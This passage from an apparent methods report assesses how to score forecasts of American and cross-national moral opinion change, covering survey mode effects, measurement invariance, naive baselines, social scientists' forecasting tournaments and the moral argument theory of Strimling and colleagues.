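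A change in interview format may have caused an apparent drop in religious belief in the GSS. The share of respondents who called the Bible the word of God was 29.2% in 2018. It was 29.9% among people interviewed in person or by phone in 2022, but only 20% to 22%, depending on the answer options, in the web interviews of 2021 and 2022. According to Baptist Standard's *Did faith fall off a cliff during COVID*, Hout noticed that several measures of intense religion dropped abruptly in the 2021 survey after decades of near stability. He and two colleagues questioned whether the change of format was responsible. Pew Research Center (2021) had a similar problem when it moved from telephone polls to a web panel. The panel appeared less religious in various ways, which made it much harder to track religious change.

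NORC's *Mode Sensitivity in the 2022 GSS* reviews 163 questions and marks 23 as probably sensitive to the interview mode, meaning whether people answer in person, by phone or online. These include questions on extramarital sex, a close relative marrying a Black person, and letting a racist give a speech. The question on abortion for any reason is among those that need further study. Questions on same-sex marriage, same-sex relations and the death penalty seem less affected, which is reassuring for comparing 1988 with 2022. NORC cautions that the differences between modes are not pure mode effects. In 2022 the staff offered some households the web first and others an interviewer first, but people could end up in either mode, and someone who ignores a web questionnaire and later agrees to an interview may be unusual in other ways.

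*Mode Effects and Temporal Continuity in the General Social Survey* weights in-person and phone respondents and web respondents to the same population totals to try to make the two groups comparable. On 70% of 143 attitude questions, the in-person and phone answers from 2022 and 2024 were closer than the web answers to those from 2016–2018. On the other 30%, the web answers were closer. This comparison cannot show which answers were more accurate, since opinion may have changed after 2018, but a real change should have appeared in both groups.

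Some evidence suggests that the problem is modest. *Public opinion trends in American society* finds that general trends in the GSS, and in a long-running election survey, stay the same when the analysis includes only face-to-face interviews. Tomova, Silverwood and Wright (2026), in *Mode effects on survey item measurement*, reviewed experiments and found effects that were generally below 0.2 standard deviations, though larger on sensitive subjects and when only one of the modes involved an interviewer. However, on a yes-or-no question that divides people evenly, 0.2 standard deviations is ten percentage points. At Rosenfeld's average of 0.34 points a year, a typical GSS attitude takes about thirty years to move that far. A mode effect that counts as small in survey research can therefore be as large as the whole change a forecaster is trying to predict. In the Netherlands, a switch from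 interviews to paper questionnaires in 2004 coincided with a six-point fall in the share of people calling themselves happy, in a series that *Pooling Time Series Based on Slightly Different Questions About the Same Topic* describes as rather stable until then.

The GSS staff now ask anyone who reports changes in 2021, 2022 or 2024 to add a warning that the new survey methods may have caused those changes. NORC's *What's New in 2024* also recommends against analyzing responses from only one interview mode. For most questions, 2018 is the safest end date for a backtest.

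### Measurement invariance

Psychologists and sociologists have a formal version of the question that these cases raise. Measurement invariance is the condition that a survey question relates to the underlying attitude in the same way across years and groups. The usual model is

x = t + l·a + e

where x is a person's answer, a is the attitude behind it, and e is everything else that affects the answer and averages out to zero. The intercept t is the answer expected from someone whose attitude is at zero. The loading l is how far the answer moves when the attitude moves by one unit. Across a whole sample, the average answer is t + l × (average attitude), so it can rise because the attitude rose or because t or l changed.

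In the invented example below, respondents answer three questions, each by rating from 0 to 10 how far a particular act can be justified. All three questions reflect one attitude, tolerance in family matters, which averaged 4 in 1990.

| Act | Loading | Intercept, 1990 | Average answer, 1990 | 2020, if only the divorce intercept rises by 1.5 | 2020, if tolerance rises by 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
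| Divorce | 1.0 | 1.0 | 5.0 | 6.5 | 6.5 |
| Abortion | 0.8 | 0.8 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 5.2 |
| Casual sex | 0.5 | 1.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.75 |

The intercept for divorce might rise because a new law made divorce routine, or because a new questionnaire described it more gently. In either case, a tester who looked only at the divorce question would see its score rise from 5.0 to 6.5. A forecaster who had predicted 6.0 would get a skill of 0.67, even if tolerance had not changed.

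With several questions, a tester can check for three levels of invariance:

- **Configural:** the same questions reflect the same attitude in every year.
- **Metric:** the loadings are equal too. This is enough to compare how the attitude relates to age or education in different years, but not to compare averages.
- **Scalar:** the intercepts are also equal, so that a difference between average answers can count as a difference in attitude.

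The tester fits the model to all the years together, first letting the loadings and intercepts vary between years, then holding the loadings equal, then holding the intercepts equal too, and checks whether the fit gets much worse at each step. In the example, the rise in the divorce intercept would worsen the fit at the last step. A backtest compares averages, so it needs scalar invariance (equal loadings and intercepts across years), or at least a few questions whose intercepts held steady.

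The method cannot test a single question, such as Gallup's on interracial marriage, because there are no other questions to compare it with. It also cannot detect a change that raises every question's intercept in proportion to its loading, as might happen if a web questionnaire made people more candid about everything. That would look like a change in attitude.

### The dispute over emancipative values

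Researchers disagree about whether failing these tests matters in practice, and the best-known argument concerns an index that would otherwise be convenient for checking predictions. In *Freedom Rising* (2013), the political scientist Christian Welzel combined twelve questions from the World Values Survey into an index of emancipative values. Three concern the independence of children, three the equality of women, three the acceptability of divorce, abortion and homosexuality, and three people's say in public life. The index covers dozens of countries and several decades.

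Alemán and Woods (2016), in *Value Orientations From the World Values Survey*, tested this index and some related ones. They concluded that most countries' scores were not comparable, and that the main exception was a small group of rich democracies. Sokolov (2018), in *The Index of Emancipative Values*, found that the answers did not fit together as the index assumes. If so, a difference between two countries' scores may partly reflect differences in how people there understand the questions.

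Welzel, Brunkert and colleagues replied in *Non-invariance? An Overstated Problem With Misconceived Causes* (2021) that much of the failure comes from arithmetic. When nearly everyone in a country gives the same answer to a question, the answers vary too little to correlate strongly with answers to other questions. If 94% of people approve of one thing and 50% approve of another, the correlation between the two cannot exceed 0.25, however closely the attitudes are linked, whereas it could reach 1 in a country where 50% approve of each. The test would find a difference between these countries even if everyone understood the questions identically. Welzel and colleagues also regard the index as a sum of separate parts, like a decathlon score, so the parts do not need to correlate. They also point out that the index relates to other features of countries, such as democracy, much as their theory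 predicts.

Meuleman and colleagues (2022) answered each point in *Why Measurement Invariance is Important in Comparative Research*. Existing statistical models for yes-or-no and ranked answers already allow for crowding at the ends of a scale. Treating the index as a sum of parts needs a theoretical justification, which they find missing, and makes the index harder to validate. A correlation with democracy doesn't show that the scores are comparable, because the bias in the scores could itself be related to democracy.

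Welzel and colleagues' arithmetic is correct and applies to any series that approaches 94%, so a tester should use the models for ranked answers. But their defense is weaker for a backtest than for the study of broad differences between countries. An index can correlate well with democracy across ninety countries and still be off by several points on one country's change between two years, and the forecaster's score depends on those few points. Scoring the twelve questions separately is safer. Each answer may still have drifted in meaning, but the tester can see which ones moved.

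### Reconstructing attitudes from old texts

None of these checks is possible for the period before regular polling, so some researchers use old texts instead. In *Text-based inference of moral sentiment change*, Xie, Ferreira Pinto and colleagues (2020) represented each word in each decade by a list of numbers based on the words that appeared near it. They then measured whether a word such as "slavery" was closer to the words psychologists associate with virtue or to those they associate with vice. Around 1800, "slavery" was about equally close to both groups, and over the next two centuries it moved towards vice.

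Ramezani, Stellar and colleagues present a more elaborate system, HistMoral, in *Historical reconstruction of human moralization with word association and text corpora*. It builds on modern experiments in which people read a word and give the first words that come to mind. For example, many people respond to "smoking" with "bad" or "addiction". A word's *moral relevance* is roughly the share of these responses that are moral terms, and its *moral polarity* compares positive moral terms with negative ones. No one has such responses for past decades, so the researchers trained a neural network to estimate the two scores from how words appear together in texts, then applied it to American writing from the 1850s to the 2000s.

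The estimates' correlation with responses that people gave between 2011 and 2018 was 0.669 for moral relevance, across 937 concepts, and 0.675 for moral polarity. These correlations are respectable, but they mean that the estimates account for a little under half of the variation between concepts. Xie and colleagues likewise did most of their checking on the 1990s, where their polarity scores had correlations of 0.43 and 0.38 with modern ratings of how pleasant words are.

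A good match with people of the 2010s doesn't establish that the scores are right for 1850. The network learned how texts relate to associations among modern people. Using it on Victorian texts again assumes measurement invariance, here that the relationship was the same then, and there are no data to test this. Changes in word meaning are an obvious reason to doubt it. In Xie and colleagues' results, "gay" has no moral relevance until modern times, but the word only came to denote homosexuality in the 1930s, so the earlier scores don't measure attitudes to gay people. HistMoral also uses language models such as BERT, which learned from Wikipedia and recent books, so modern usage may affect how it represents an old sentence.

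Ramezani and colleagues offer some historical checks. Diseases and political leaders score high on moral relevance, as earlier research would suggest. Countries and other parties to a conflict have higher relevance and more negative polarity in wartime, although the differences are small, at 0.15 and 0.17 standard deviations. These checks suggest that the scores change with events, but not that they are accurate for a contested moral question in a particular decade. Old word-association lists would be a better test. Grace Kent and Aaron Rosanoff published the responses of 1,000 people in 1910, but most of the 100 words they used were everyday words such as "table" and "dark".

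Even a perfect score would measure how published writers used a word, not what percentage of people approved of something. Ramezani and colleagues acknowledge that genre and editorial policy affect this usage. A tester could use HistMoral to estimate when writers began to treat a subject as a moral one, but should not score forecasts of public opinion against it.

### Checks before using a series as an answer key

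1. Get the exact wording, answer options, preceding questions and interview mode for every year from the original questionnaires. Summary articles can be wrong, as the one on interracial marriage shows.
2. Mark every year in which any of these changed, and calculate how much of the total change happened between readings that used the same method.
3. Look for a split-ballot experiment that compares the old version with the new one. The difference between the two groups is the best available estimate of the artifact.
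4. Calculate the change with and without people who had no opinion. If the two results differ by much, find out why before fixing the counting rule.
5. Compare response rates at the two dates, and avoid an end date at which the mode had just changed.
6. See whether another organization's series on the same subject moved by a similar amount. People's memories of what they used to think are no substitute.
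7. If several questions reflect the same attitude, test for scalar invariance across the years.
8. Add up the artifacts that remain possible and compare them with the recorded change, before seeing any forecasts. Same-sex marriage passes easily, with a rise of about 56 points and doubts amounting to a few. Belief in the literal truth of the Bible between 2018 and 2022 fails, because the fall is seven to nine points on the web and zero in person, and the tester should drop it.

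## Simple statistical baselines and the record of social scientists

Once testers have a survey series that measures the same attitude throughout, they need a naive baseline, which is a forecast from a simple rule that anyone could have applied at the forecast date. Four such rules are commonly used or easy to construct.

The *historical mean* is the average of all past readings, and it works well when opinion wobbles around a fixed level. A *random walk* is a series in which each change is unpredictable, so the best forecast is the latest reading, or "no change". A *linear trend* extends the past rate of change. *Cohort replacement alone* assumes that nobody changes their mind, so that average opinion moves only through the turnover of generations:

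forecast = latest reading + share of adults replaced × (support among newcomers − support among those who died)

A forecast of no change is harder to beat than it sounds. Rosenfeld cites Benjamin Page and Robert Shapiro, who found that average opinion was fundamentally stable across more than 1,000 repeated questions between 1935 and 1990. If opinion moves at the GSS average of 0.34 points a year, a forecast of no change is off by less than five points after fourteen years.

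### Forecasting same-sex marriage from 2004

A "no change" forecast does badly on the GSS question about same-sex marriage. By 2004, the GSS had asked the question only twice. In 1988, 11.8% agreed. For 2004, *Every demographic group has grown in support for marriage equality*, from the campaign group Why Marriage Matters, gives 30%. The group doesn't name the survey, but its figure for 2022 matches the GSS, and Pew Research Center found 31% in favor in 2004. A forecaster who assumed no change from 2004 would have predicted about 30% for 2018, when support was 67.6% on the version of the question without "should".

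| Baseline | Calculation | Forecast for 2018 | Error (points) | Skill against "no change" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Historical mean | (11.8 + 30) ÷ 2 | 21% | 47 | −0.24 |
| No change | Latest reading | 30% | 38 | 0 |
| Cohort replacement alone | 30 + 0.2 × (50 − 15) | 37% | 31 | 0.19 |
| Linear trend | 30 + 14 × (18.2 ÷ 16) | 46% | 22 | 0.42 |

The cohort row is based on the assumptions that newcomers replaced a fifth of adults in fourteen years, that half of the newcomers were in favor, and that 15% of those who died had been in favor. A forecaster would instead estimate these figures from the ages of the 2004 respondents. But better figures could not have made this baseline accurate, because support would have reached only 50% even if every newcomer had been in favor and everyone who died had been opposed.

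Many people must therefore have changed their minds. Burge (2019) finds in the GSS that support grew gradually among the youngest respondents and suddenly among the oldest. By 2018 a third of the oldest evangelicals were in favor, roughly double the share in 2012.

The linear trend did best, but it was far too slow. It predicted a rise of 16 points in fourteen years, whereas AP-NORC Center's *Same-Sex Marriage and Gay Rights* reports that support rose 8 points between 2012 and 2014 alone. It predicted 46% support for 2018, which was the actual figure in 2010.

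A trend line's forecast also depends heavily on which readings it uses. Gallup asks whether the law should recognize same-sex marriages as valid. Support was 27% in the first poll, in 1996, and Gallup (2024) reports 42% in May 2004 and 67% in May 2018. A line through the 1996 and 2004 readings gives 68% for 2018, 1 point too high. But support had fallen to 37% by August 2005, and a line from 1996 through that reading gives only 51%. The same rule is off by 1, 16 or 22 points, depending on the survey and the month, so the tester has to choose the readings before looking at the outcome.

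Any forecast between 46% and 89% would have beaten all four baselines on this question, which would not have been very impressive. On abortion, Pew's figure was 60% in both 1995 and 2026, so no forecaster could have beaten the "no change" baseline.

### Direction, size and calibration

The simplest score is the share of forecasts that get the direction of change right. It suits theories that predict only a rise or a fall, but it gives the same score to someone who forecast 31% in 2004 as to someone who forecast 68%. A pass mark of 50% would also be too low, since always predicting a liberal shift would have been right for about 80% of the GSS attitudes that moved in either direction.

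Scoring by the size of the error, as the skill formula does, causes trouble when the questions have different units, since an error of one point means little on a percentage and a great deal on a seven-point scale. The statisticians Rob Hyndman and Anne Koehler proposed a remedy, the mean absolute scaled error (MASE):

MASE = average error of the forecasts ÷ average change between consecutive past readings

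Suppose a monthly series has been 50, 51, 50, 52 and 51. Ignoring direction, the changes are 1, 1, 2 and 1, with an average of 1.25. A forecaster predicts 51 for each of the next three months, and the actual values are 53, 54 and 52. The average error is 2, so the MASE is 2 ÷ 1.25 = 1.6. Lower is better, and a score of 1 means the average error equals that of predicting "no change" one month ahead in the past series. Errors usually grow the further ahead one forecasts, so a forecast for a whole year can score above 1 and still be better than "no change" over that year. MASE also needs a regular series, and for same-sex marriage in 2004 the GSS had only one past change to divide by.

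A forecaster is well calibrated if events given a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time, or if outcomes fall inside the forecaster's 90% ranges about 90% of the time. Checking this takes dozens of forecasts. A well-calibrated forecaster may still be unable to tell one issue from another. For example, someone who gave every one of those moving GSS attitudes an 80% chance of becoming more liberal would be well calibrated. The Brier score penalizes both poor calibration and failure to distinguish likely outcomes from unlikely ones.

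### The Forecasting Collaborative's tournaments

In *Insights into the accuracy of social scientists' forecasts of societal change* (2023), the Forecasting Collaborative, a large group of behavioral, social and data scientists, tested how well its members could forecast twelve monthly American series. Three tracked life satisfaction, positive sentiment and negative sentiment in the language of Twitter posts. Three came from opinion polls: support for each of the two main parties, and political polarization, measured as the gap between Republicans and Democrats in approval of the president. The other six covered bias against Black Americans, bias against Asian Americans, and the stereotype that links men with careers and women with family, with an explicit and an implicit measure of each. For the explicit measures, volunteers on a website stated their views. The implicit measures were based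 on how quickly the volunteers paired words or faces.

Each team received 39 months of data, from January 2017 to March 2020, and forecast every month from May 2020 to April 2021 for as many of the series as it chose. In this first tournament, 86 teams submitted 359 forecasts. Six months later the organizers released newer data and ran a second tournament for the remaining six months, in which 120 teams submitted 546 forecasts. They also gave the original data to 802 members of the public. The baselines were the historical mean, a random walk and a linear trend.

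On average, the scientists were no more accurate than the public or the simple baselines. The table shows the results for each series, where "yes" means a statistically significant advantage.

| Series | Scientists' MASE, first tournament | Beat the public? | Beat all three baselines, first tournament? | Beat all three, second? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender–career stereotype, explicit | 1.04 | Yes | Yes | No |
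| Positive sentiment | 1.22 | No | No | No |
| Gender–career stereotype, implicit | 1.37 | Yes | No | Yes |
| Political polarization | 1.92 | Yes | No | No |
| Bias against Asian Americans, implicit | 2.19 | No | No | Yes |
| Support for Democrats | 3.05 | No | No | No |
| Bias against Asian Americans, explicit | 3.41 | No | No | Yes |
| Life satisfaction | 3.69 | Yes | No | No |
| Negative sentiment | 3.75 | No | No | No |
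| Bias against Black Americans, explicit | 4.68 | No | No | Yes |
| Support for Republicans | 5.30 | No | No | No |
| Bias against Black Americans, implicit | 5.92 | No | No | Yes |

For comparison, in M4, a forecasting competition with 100,000 time series from business, economics and other fields, the median entrant scored about 1.8 and a forecast of "no change" scored 1.89.

The scientists' only win over the baselines in the first tournament is doubtful. The organizers, Grossmann, Rotella and colleagues, simulated each baseline thousands of times, for instance by drawing past values at random, which adds noise. They acknowledge in the article's supplement that a plain average of past data would have beaten the scientists on the explicit gender stereotype. But the scientists' tie with the public depends on the statistical model. A simpler model, which assumes that the gap between scientists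 and public is the same for every series, puts the scientists significantly ahead, but it accounts for only about 1% of the variation in accuracy.

In the second tournament, the scientists did somewhat better than the average of the three baselines. But on eight of the twelve series, at least one baseline did about as well or better. On polarization, a linear trend had about half the scientists' error.

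Teams that used past data were more accurate than the roughly 40% that relied on theory or intuition alone, although the most accurate forecast of life satisfaction in the first tournament was a guess made without any data. Simple statistical models beat complicated ones. Teams also did better if they had members from several disciplines, members who had published on the subject, or members who had entered forecasting tournaments before. All these effects were small, and most of the variation the analysis could explain came from some series being harder to predict than others. More confident teams were no more accurate. Only one of the first tournament's winning teams won again in the second.

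### How much the tournaments say about moral change

The tournaments took place in the first year of the pandemic, which makes the scores look worse than they might have in a normal year, because MASE divides errors from 2020 and 2021 by the monthly changes of a calmer period. Forecasts for the first six months had larger errors than those for the last six (3.16 against 2.59), although errors would normally grow as forecasts reach further ahead. Many teams had started from the latest figures, but several series then jumped, and some later drifted back. Among teams that entered both tournaments, the average error for the same six months fell from 2.54 to 1.99 once they had data from the pandemic. The Collaborative accepts that social scientists might do better in ordinary times. But the baselines were tested on the same year and used no theory of how people respond to disease, while psychologists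 did have such theories, which was partly why the organizers had picked these subjects.

None of the twelve series measures judgments of whether an act is right or wrong. The four on racial bias come closest. The scientists beat all three baselines on all four in the second tournament, after failing to do so on any of them in the first. The Collaborative tentatively suggests that the killing of George Floyd in May 2020 set off a change in racial awareness that nobody could have foreseen when the first tournament opened. If so, the scientists could follow a moral shift that had begun but could not predict its start.

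The teams also volunteered and had no money at stake, although many members were established scholars and the organizers published the rankings.

### Psychologists' quick judgments

A companion study, *On the Accuracy, Media Representation, and Public Perception of Psychological Scientists' Judgments* (Hutcherson, Sharpinskyi and colleagues, 2023), tested judgments that took far less work. In April and early May 2020, the researchers asked 717 scientists, mostly psychologists, how the pandemic would change American society, without giving them past data. After six months, reliable figures were available for ten subjects, and the scientists had predicted the direction of change correctly 50.5% of the time, about the same as chance.

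| Subject | Right direction after six months | Right direction after a year |
|---|---|---|
| Depression | 89% | 9% |
| Political polarization | 73% | – |
| Trust in other people | 61% | – |
| Charitable giving | 59% | 38% |
| Violent crime | 54% | 65% |
| Traditionalism | 50% | – |
| Concern about climate change | 42% | – |
| Individualism | 35% | – |
| Loneliness | 17% | 21% |
| Life satisfaction | 13% | – |
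| Birth rate | – | 54% |

After a year the average was 35.1%, significantly worse than chance. But that average covers only five outcomes, and depression affects it most. All the scientists forecast depression and the birth rate, but only the 316 in the later group forecast the other three. If depression had moved in the other direction, the average would have been around 60%. The study's margin of error is about two points either way because it included many scientists, but the effective sample size for judging their skill is at most five.

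The scientists did no better than 394 members of the public, and those who claimed expertise in a subject predicted it no better than the others. The Collaborative did find that experts did better, but it measured expertise by publications rather than self-ratings. More confident forecasters were right about the direction of change slightly more often, but they overestimated its size by more. Scientists were less confident than the public, which was appropriate given their results.

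Hutcherson and colleagues also asked 270 scientists in the autumn of 2020 what had already changed over the previous six months. They were right 51.9% of the time. Much of the difficulty therefore lay in recognizing change, not only in predicting it. Interviewed for *Mega project raises questions about psychological scientists' accuracy in predicting societal change* (Kara-Yakoubian, 2023), Grossmann calls the predictions "off-the-cuff" and notes that the study did not cover scientists who work in groups or model past data. The tournaments did cover them, and he describes those results as similarly disappointing.

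### From one year to several decades

A theory that correctly identifies the drift in an attitude could fail a one-year forecasting tournament and still be useful over thirty years. Suppose an attitude drifts by 0.34 points a year, while unpredictable events push it up or down by about 1.5 points a year. After h years, the drift adds up to 0.34 × h points, but the random pushes partly cancel, so their typical total is only 1.5 × √h. After one year, the drift is 0.34 points and the typical noise is 1.5, so no forecaster could show much skill. After thirty years, the drift is 10.2 points, which exceeds the typical noise of 8.2.

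But a linear trend captures the same drift without any theory. To beat it over decades, a forecaster has to anticipate when a trend will begin, speed up or reverse, as support for the death penalty did after 1966 and again after 1994. The Collaborative's teams were weak at this. They tended to start from the last few readings and underestimate how far opinion and mood would move.

Academic standing and confidence are therefore poor reasons to trust a long-range moral forecast. Sociologists and formal methods, such as predicting opinion from the arguments for each position, need a record of beating both a "no change" forecast and a linear trend on questions chosen without knowledge of the outcomes, including some where the trend later changed direction.

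## Forecasting opinion from the arguments for each position

Pontus Strimling, Irina Vartanova, Fredrik Jansson and Kimmo Eriksson, who work in Sweden, have the best claim to such a record. Their *moral argument theory* predicts how opinion on an issue will change, based on the kinds of argument people use for each side.

The theory borrows from moral foundations theory in psychology, which sorts moral arguments into a few kinds. In surveys, nearly everyone treats harm, fairness and liberty as relevant to right and wrong. Conservatives also give weight to loyalty, authority and purity, which matter much less to liberals. An argument from fairness can therefore persuade more of the population than an argument from purity. A position's *argument advantage* is how much more support it has from harm, fairness and liberty arguments than the opposing position has. The theory predicts that the position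 with the advantage will gain ground, and that it will gain faster when the advantage is larger.

Supporters of same-sex marriage argue mostly from fairness and liberty, and opponents from purity and authority, so the supporters have a large advantage. Strimling says in Stockholm University's *New scientific model can predict moral and political development* that both sides of the euthanasia debate have powerful arguments, so opinion on it changes more slowly.

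### How the model works

Eriksson and Strimling (2015), in *Group differences in broadness of values may drive dynamics of public opinion*, proposed the mathematical model behind the theory. Strimling, Eriksson and colleagues (2025), in *Global directions of change in moral norms*, give a version with two types of people. It runs in small steps of time:

1. Each person has a small chance, d, of hearing someone else's argument. The speaker is a random member of the population.
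2. If the speaker holds the opposite opinion, the listener may switch.
3. A conservative switches with probability s, whichever side the argument supports.
4. A liberal switches *to* the advantaged opinion with probability s, but *away* from it with the lower probability (1 − a) × s, where a is the size of the advantage.

Suppose there are 1,000 liberals and 1,000 conservatives, half of each group supports a policy, a is 0.4, and d × s is 0.1. Of the 500 liberals who oppose the policy, 50 are in a position to be persuaded, and half of those hear from a supporter, so 25 switch to supporting it. Another 25 liberals would switch the other way, but the advantage reduces this to 15, so support among liberals rises to 51%. Among conservatives, 25 people switch each way, so support stays at 50%. In the next step, conservatives meet slightly more supporters than opponents because more liberals now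 support the policy, and conservative support rises to 50.05%.

If l is the share of liberals who hold the advantaged opinion, p is its share in the whole population and q is the proportion of liberals, the two groups' changes add up to

change in p = d × s × q × a × l × (1 − p).

Support for a position grows faster when its argument advantage is larger and when there are more liberals. Growth slows as p, the share of people who hold the position, approaches 1, because few people are left to persuade. Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling (2024), in *A cultural evolution theory for contemporary polarization trends in moral opinions*, discuss the hypothesis that opinion follows an S-shaped curve among liberals and a similar, later one among conservatives. If so, the gap between the two groups would widen before it narrows.

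None of the formula's terms can be negative, so it predicts that support for the advantaged opinion never falls and that an opinion with even a tiny advantage eventually wins over everyone. Because the theory treats advantages as fixed, it can't by itself explain reversals like those on the death penalty. The researchers attribute such departures to events with a temporary effect, but American support for executions rose for 28 years, which makes that explanation less plausible.

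Evidence for the persuasion step is mixed. In *Susceptibility to Moral Arguments Among Liberals and Conservatives*, Jansson and Strimling (2025) gave 375 people moral arguments on nine issues. Their findings supported the idea that arguments from harm and fairness work on a wider range of people. Strimling and colleagues acknowledge that earlier experiments had conflicting results.

### From ratings to a forecast

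The researchers measure an advantage by asking survey respondents a yes-or-no moral question and showing them a list of general arguments, such as "someone is denied his or her rights". Respondents tick the arguments that justify their own answer, then the ones they would expect from people who gave the opposite answer. The invented example below concerns whether prisoners should be allowed to vote.

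| Kind of argument | Share ticking it for "yes" | Share ticking it for "no" | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm | 0.20 | 0.30 | −0.10 |
| Violence | 0.05 | 0.25 | −0.20 |
| Fairness | 0.80 | 0.30 | +0.50 |
| Liberty | 0.70 | 0.10 | +0.60 |
| Authority (not counted) | 0.10 | 0.60 | – |

The average of the four differences that count is 0.20, which is the argument advantage of "yes". The scale runs from −1 to 1.

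The next step is to turn 0.20 into a speed. In *Predicting how US public opinion on moral issues will change* (2022), Strimling, Vartanova and Eriksson measure opinion in logits. The logit of a share y is the natural logarithm of y ÷ (1 − y), and its use keeps every forecast between 0% and 100%. They estimated the past drift of 97 GSS opinions, fitted a straight line relating drift to argument advantage, and got

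drift = 0.00 + 0.24 × argument advantage.

The paper doesn't state the unit of time, but the size of its forecasts fits the usual two-year gap between GSS surveys. The drift for prisoners' votes is then 0.048 every two years. If 40% were in favor in 2018, the logit was −0.405. Six steps later, in 2030, it would be −0.405 + 6 × 0.048 = −0.117, or 47% in favor. With an advantage of 0.50, the forecast would be 58%.

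This calculation uses only the starting level from the history of prisoners' votes. The method can therefore forecast opinion on an issue that interviewers have asked about only once, which a trend line cannot do.

### Tests on past American opinion

The group's first large test, published in 2019, compared argument ratings with 44 years of GSS polling. It covered 74 issues, according to the Institute for Futures Studies' *74 predictions on moral and political development*. Positions with an advantage were more popular among liberals and gained support among both liberals and conservatives, with faster gains where the advantage was larger. Support for gay rights and for racial and gender equality grew quickly, as predicted, while support for abortion rights, affirmative action and a right to suicide grew slowly. *Trends in public opinion*, a conference abstract by Strimling, Vartanova and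 colleagues, describes conservatives as always catching up with changes that liberals lead.

*Cognitive ability and ideology join forces in the culture war*, a later analysis of 35 policies, reports a correlation of 0.79 between advantage and trend, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.62 to 0.89. That is high for social science, but it describes changes that had already happened.

The 2022 paper also backtested three methods, measuring how well each would have predicted the answers to 63 moral questions in the 2018 GSS from earlier starting points. The table gives each method's typical error (the square root of its average squared error).

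| Starting year | Argument advantage | Linear trend in logits | No change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 4.5 points | 5.3 points | 6.7 points |
| 2012 | 5.0 | 5.3 | 6.7 |
| 2014 | 3.9 | 4.3 | 4.8 |
| 2016 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.9 |

Argument advantage predicted better than the trend line in every year except 2016, when the two did about equally well. The trend line used each question's whole history, so a line through only recent readings might have predicted better on issues where change had sped up.

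A more serious problem is that the forecast "from 2010" used opinion data only up to that year but argument ratings that the group published in 2021, so the test doesn't rule out look-ahead bias.

### Forecasts published before the outcome

In the same paper's second test, the researchers avoided this problem by registering forecasts for 102 opinions before the next GSS data came out. The forecasts cover every second year from 2020 to 2030 and come with 50% prediction intervals (Strimling, Vartanova and Eriksson, 2022, *Supplementary Table 1. Forecasts 2020*). The researchers also defined success beforehand as a smaller average squared error than a forecast of no change.

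The pandemic delayed the survey to 2021, so the researchers made the predicted changes 50% larger to cover three years. The new survey included 60 of the 102 opinions. The typical error was 5.5 points when predicting from argument advantage, 5.5 when predicting from the trend, and 5.7 when predicting no change. The forecast succeeded by their criterion. Its skill score, calculated from squared errors, was 0.09, compared with 0.56 in the backtest from 2010.

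The confidence interval for the method's advantage over a forecast of "no change" excludes zero, but it accounts only for sampling error in the polls. It doesn't show whether the method would also do better on a different set of issues. The researchers sorted the 60 questions into 21 themes, and even those overlap, so the effective sample size is much smaller than 60.

Some of the largest errors concerned free speech for people who want the military to run the country. Predictions based on argument advantage were typically off by 12.7 points on these questions, compared with 11.3 for predictions of no change. Most of the interviews took place after a mob attacked the Capitol in January 2021, and the researchers think the attack and the protests over George Floyd's murder shifted opinion in ways no theory of arguments could predict. They removed 14 questions on free speech for militarists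 and racists, the treatment of African Americans, and police violence.

| Measure | All 60 questions | Without the 14 |
|---|---|---|
| Typical error, argument advantage | 5.5 points | 4.0 points |
| Typical error, trend | 5.5 | 4.3 |
| Typical error, no change | 5.7 | 4.6 |
| Right direction, argument advantage | 68% | 76% |
| Right direction, trend | 60% | 61% |

Without those questions, argument advantage significantly beats the trend as well. But the researchers acknowledge that they chose which questions to remove after seeing the errors, and removing the worst-predicted subjects makes any forecaster look better. The switch to web interviews also complicates the result, since it could have made the forecasts more or less accurate.

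The method often predicted the direction of change correctly but greatly underestimated its size. Approval of spanking fell by 11.6 points and support for legal marijuana rose by 7.4, but the method forecast a fall and a rise of only about two points each. In the Institute for Futures Studies' *The triumph of secular individualism*, Strimling says the model "did considerably better than all known methods for predicting opinion change". That fits the backtest, but in the 2021 results as registered, the model only matched a trend line.

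The group doesn't appear to have scored its forecasts for 2022 or 2024. An undated Swedish policy brief from the Institute for Futures Studies recommends the method to government agencies and marketers but cites only the 2021 result. Answers to two GSS questions suggest that the method would have difficulty forecasting 2024. The share of Americans who said same-sex relations were "not wrong at all" was 57% in 2018, 62% in 2021 and 55% in 2024. The theory predicts a steady rise, so a forecast of no change from 2018 would have been more accurate for 2024. The theory also predicts that support for legal abortion for any reason will change slowly, but it rose from 50% in 2018 to 60% in 2024.

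Gallup's figures since 2022 have also contradicted the theory on several sexual and family issues. Good Faith Media's *Gallup Poll Finds Increasingly Restrictive Beliefs on Morality of Several Issues* (2026) reports that acceptance of having a baby outside marriage fell from 70% to 58% in four years. The researchers expect their forecasts to be more accurate over longer periods, as the effects of events fade, so 2030 will be a fairer test.

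### Britain and 94 societies

If arguments drive opinion, and people in different countries use the same arguments, opinion should move similarly across those countries. *Opinion Trends on Moral Issues* (Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling, 2022) compared 98 issues in the United States with 108 in the United Kingdom. On the 27 issues polled in both countries, it found a "remarkable similarity" between the trends, and argument ratings predicted the trends well in each country. However, the two countries are not independent cases, so the trends could be similar because opinion in one influenced opinion in the other.

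The 2025 study tested the idea much more widely, on 33 questions from the WVS and the ISSP in 94 societies. The researchers reduced each answer to yes or no. On the ten-point scales, for instance, they counted 7 to 10 as "can be justified" and 1 to 4 as "cannot", and dropped 5 and 6. They then used a statistical model to estimate one rate of change per question across all the countries where it was asked, with a separate starting level for each country. They also recruited 628 Americans and 337 Greeks to rate how well seven kinds of argument applied to each side.

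Before collecting the ratings, the researchers preregistered a test on 25 of the questions, limited to countries with reasonably free speech and complete data. The correlation between argument advantage and rate of change was 0.87 for ten WVS questions in 50 societies and 0.54 for fifteen ISSP questions in 14 societies. These estimates are imprecise because there were so few questions, and the ISSP correlation could plausibly be anywhere from 0.04 to 0.83. Across all 33 questions, the correlation was 0.63. Positions with an advantage in arguments from loyalty, authority and purity tended to lose support, with a correlation of −0.65.

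Other predictions also held. Rates of change in an earlier period correlated at 0.66 with rates in a later one. Among the 48 societies with suitable data, those where people relied more on harm and fairness than on the other moral foundations had moved further towards the advantaged side and kept moving faster.

The table shows some of the successes and failures. Change is measured in log odds per decade. A change of +0.64 multiplies the ratio of supporters to opponents by 1.9, which would take a country from 30% support to 45%.

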